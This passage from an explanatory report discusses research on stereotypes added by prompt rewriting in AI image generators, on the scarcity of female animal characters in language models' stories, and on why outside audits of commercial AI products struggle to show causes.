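These scores describe text, so Urman and colleagues also tested whether the rewriting changes the pictures. They gave both the original prompts and GPT-Image-1.5's rewritten ones to SDXL Lightning and Flux 2 Dev, which have no rewriting layer, and kept all the generation settings the same. Each image model's own biases affected both sets of pictures, so a consistent difference between the sets had to come from the rewriting. The prompts were in English and covered the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and India. A separate model described every picture in words, and the researchers applied the same two scores to the descriptions.

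Rewriting prompts raised the average flattening score from 0.75 to 0.86 on SDXL and from 0.85 to 0.98 on Flux. Markedness rose significantly for all four countries on Flux and for three on SDXL. On each model, 13 to 15 words became significantly more common in the descriptions, and one or two became less common. Kangaroos and the outback became distinctive of Australia only with rewritten prompts, as did pubs and cobblestones for the United Kingdom. India was a partial exception because the image models already drew bindis and dhotis from the original prompts, though rewriting added marigolds and the Taj Mahal.

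This is good evidence that the rewritten text causes stereotyped pictures. The main experiment covers only one company's rewriter and four English-speaking countries, although a smaller test on Switzerland separated the effects of translation and rewriting and found that both mattered. The evidence doesn't establish how much of a finished product's stereotyping comes from the rewriter. In the three commercial systems, only 33% to 46% of the words that distinguished the descriptions of a place's pictures also distinguished its rewritten prompts. The rest must come from the image model or from noise in the descriptions.

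Barve and colleagues used prompt rewriting to reduce stereotypes, so the harm depends on what a particular rewriter adds. A company could change the rewriter without retraining its image model. Correcting the sampler would be a clumsier fix, because the sampler runs after the prompt has been rewritten. Once the prompt asks for a pub on a cobbled street, a sampler can make the street less typical only by working against the prompt. Similarly, if a rewriter turned "a doctor" into "a man in a white coat", a sampler that aimed for half women would have to work against the prompt.

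### Female animals in children's stories

Text generators can leave a group out by avoiding the subject. In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) asked six language models to continue a story in which an animal says, "I must go to the river." They varied the animal, the destination and the temperature, collected 23,800 stories, and recorded the pronouns for the main character. They compared the results with a survey in which 1,327 people, mostly recruited through the online magazine The Pudding, had continued nearly the same story.

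| Writer | Neutral or no pronoun | Male | Female | Female share of gendered characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | 85.3% | 11.5% | 3.2% | 22% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 71.9% | 27.9% | 0.2% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 40.2% | 2.8% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.6% | 62.7% | 1.7% | 3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% | 3% |
| People | 46.7% | 39.8% | 13.4% | 25% |

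The last column follows from the two before it. Overall, 2.2% of the models' characters were female, and about half of those were cats. Finkley and colleagues say people were six times as likely as the models to write a female character. But the people wrote only about the river, and on that topic 2.8% of the models' characters were female, so a fairer ratio is just under five.

Animals in published children's books also tend to be male. The Pudding (2025) recorded the pronouns, titles and family words used for animals in 300 popular children's books. *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (UW News, 2026) reports that most of the common animals were usually male, except for cats, ducks and birds. More than 90% of the frogs and wolves were male.

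Finkley and colleagues suspect that developers train models to avoid gender as a safeguard against bias, and argue that this erases female characters. Neutral language does reduce the number of female characters in the table, but OLMo 3, the most neutral model, came closest to people's gender balance when it did choose a gender. GPT-5.1 was the least neutral and among the most lopsided. Making models less neutral could therefore just produce more male animals.

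Changing the temperature made little difference, which isn't surprising at the values tested. If a model chose the gender in one step, with probabilities of 2% for female, 40% for male and 58% for neutral, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.25 would lift the female share only to about 4%. A sampler that set the share directly could raise it much further.

### What audits can't show

Companies rarely disclose enough about their training data for an auditor to tell whether a model copies an imbalance in that data or amplifies it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) mentions public internet data, material from partners, and information from users and trainers, but not who appears in any of it. Auditors can compare a product's output with outside figures, such as US employment statistics or counts of the animals in 300 books, but those figures don't show what was in the training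 data.

The sampler may be hidden too. OpenAI says that 4o image generation is an autoregressive model, which builds its output piece by piece, whereas DALL-E was a diffusion model. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws* reports that the company declined to say which approach its next major version, Images 2.0, uses. An auditor therefore can't assume that a method for steering diffusion models would work on Images 2.0.

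Audits also go out of date quickly. OpenAI released GPT-Image-1.5 in December 2025. Balestrio tested it in January and Urman and colleagues in April, the month Images 2.0 replaced it as the default. Images 2.5 followed in September. Neither OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for Images 2.0 nor the one for Images 2.5 gives figures on gender, race or skin tone, although the 2025 card did. There are therefore no official figures to show whether the earlier improvement lasted. A company can also change a product's hidden instructions without renaming it, so two audits that name the same product may have tested different systems.

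When a result changes, an outsider usually can't identify the cause. A new release may combine new data, new filters and a new architecture, as Alvero and colleagues point out about the apparent decline in Midjourney's beauty bias. Access to rewritten prompts helps isolate one part of the system, but companies control that access. Urman and colleagues planned to include xAI's generator but had to leave it out after xAI stopped providing the rewritten prompts.
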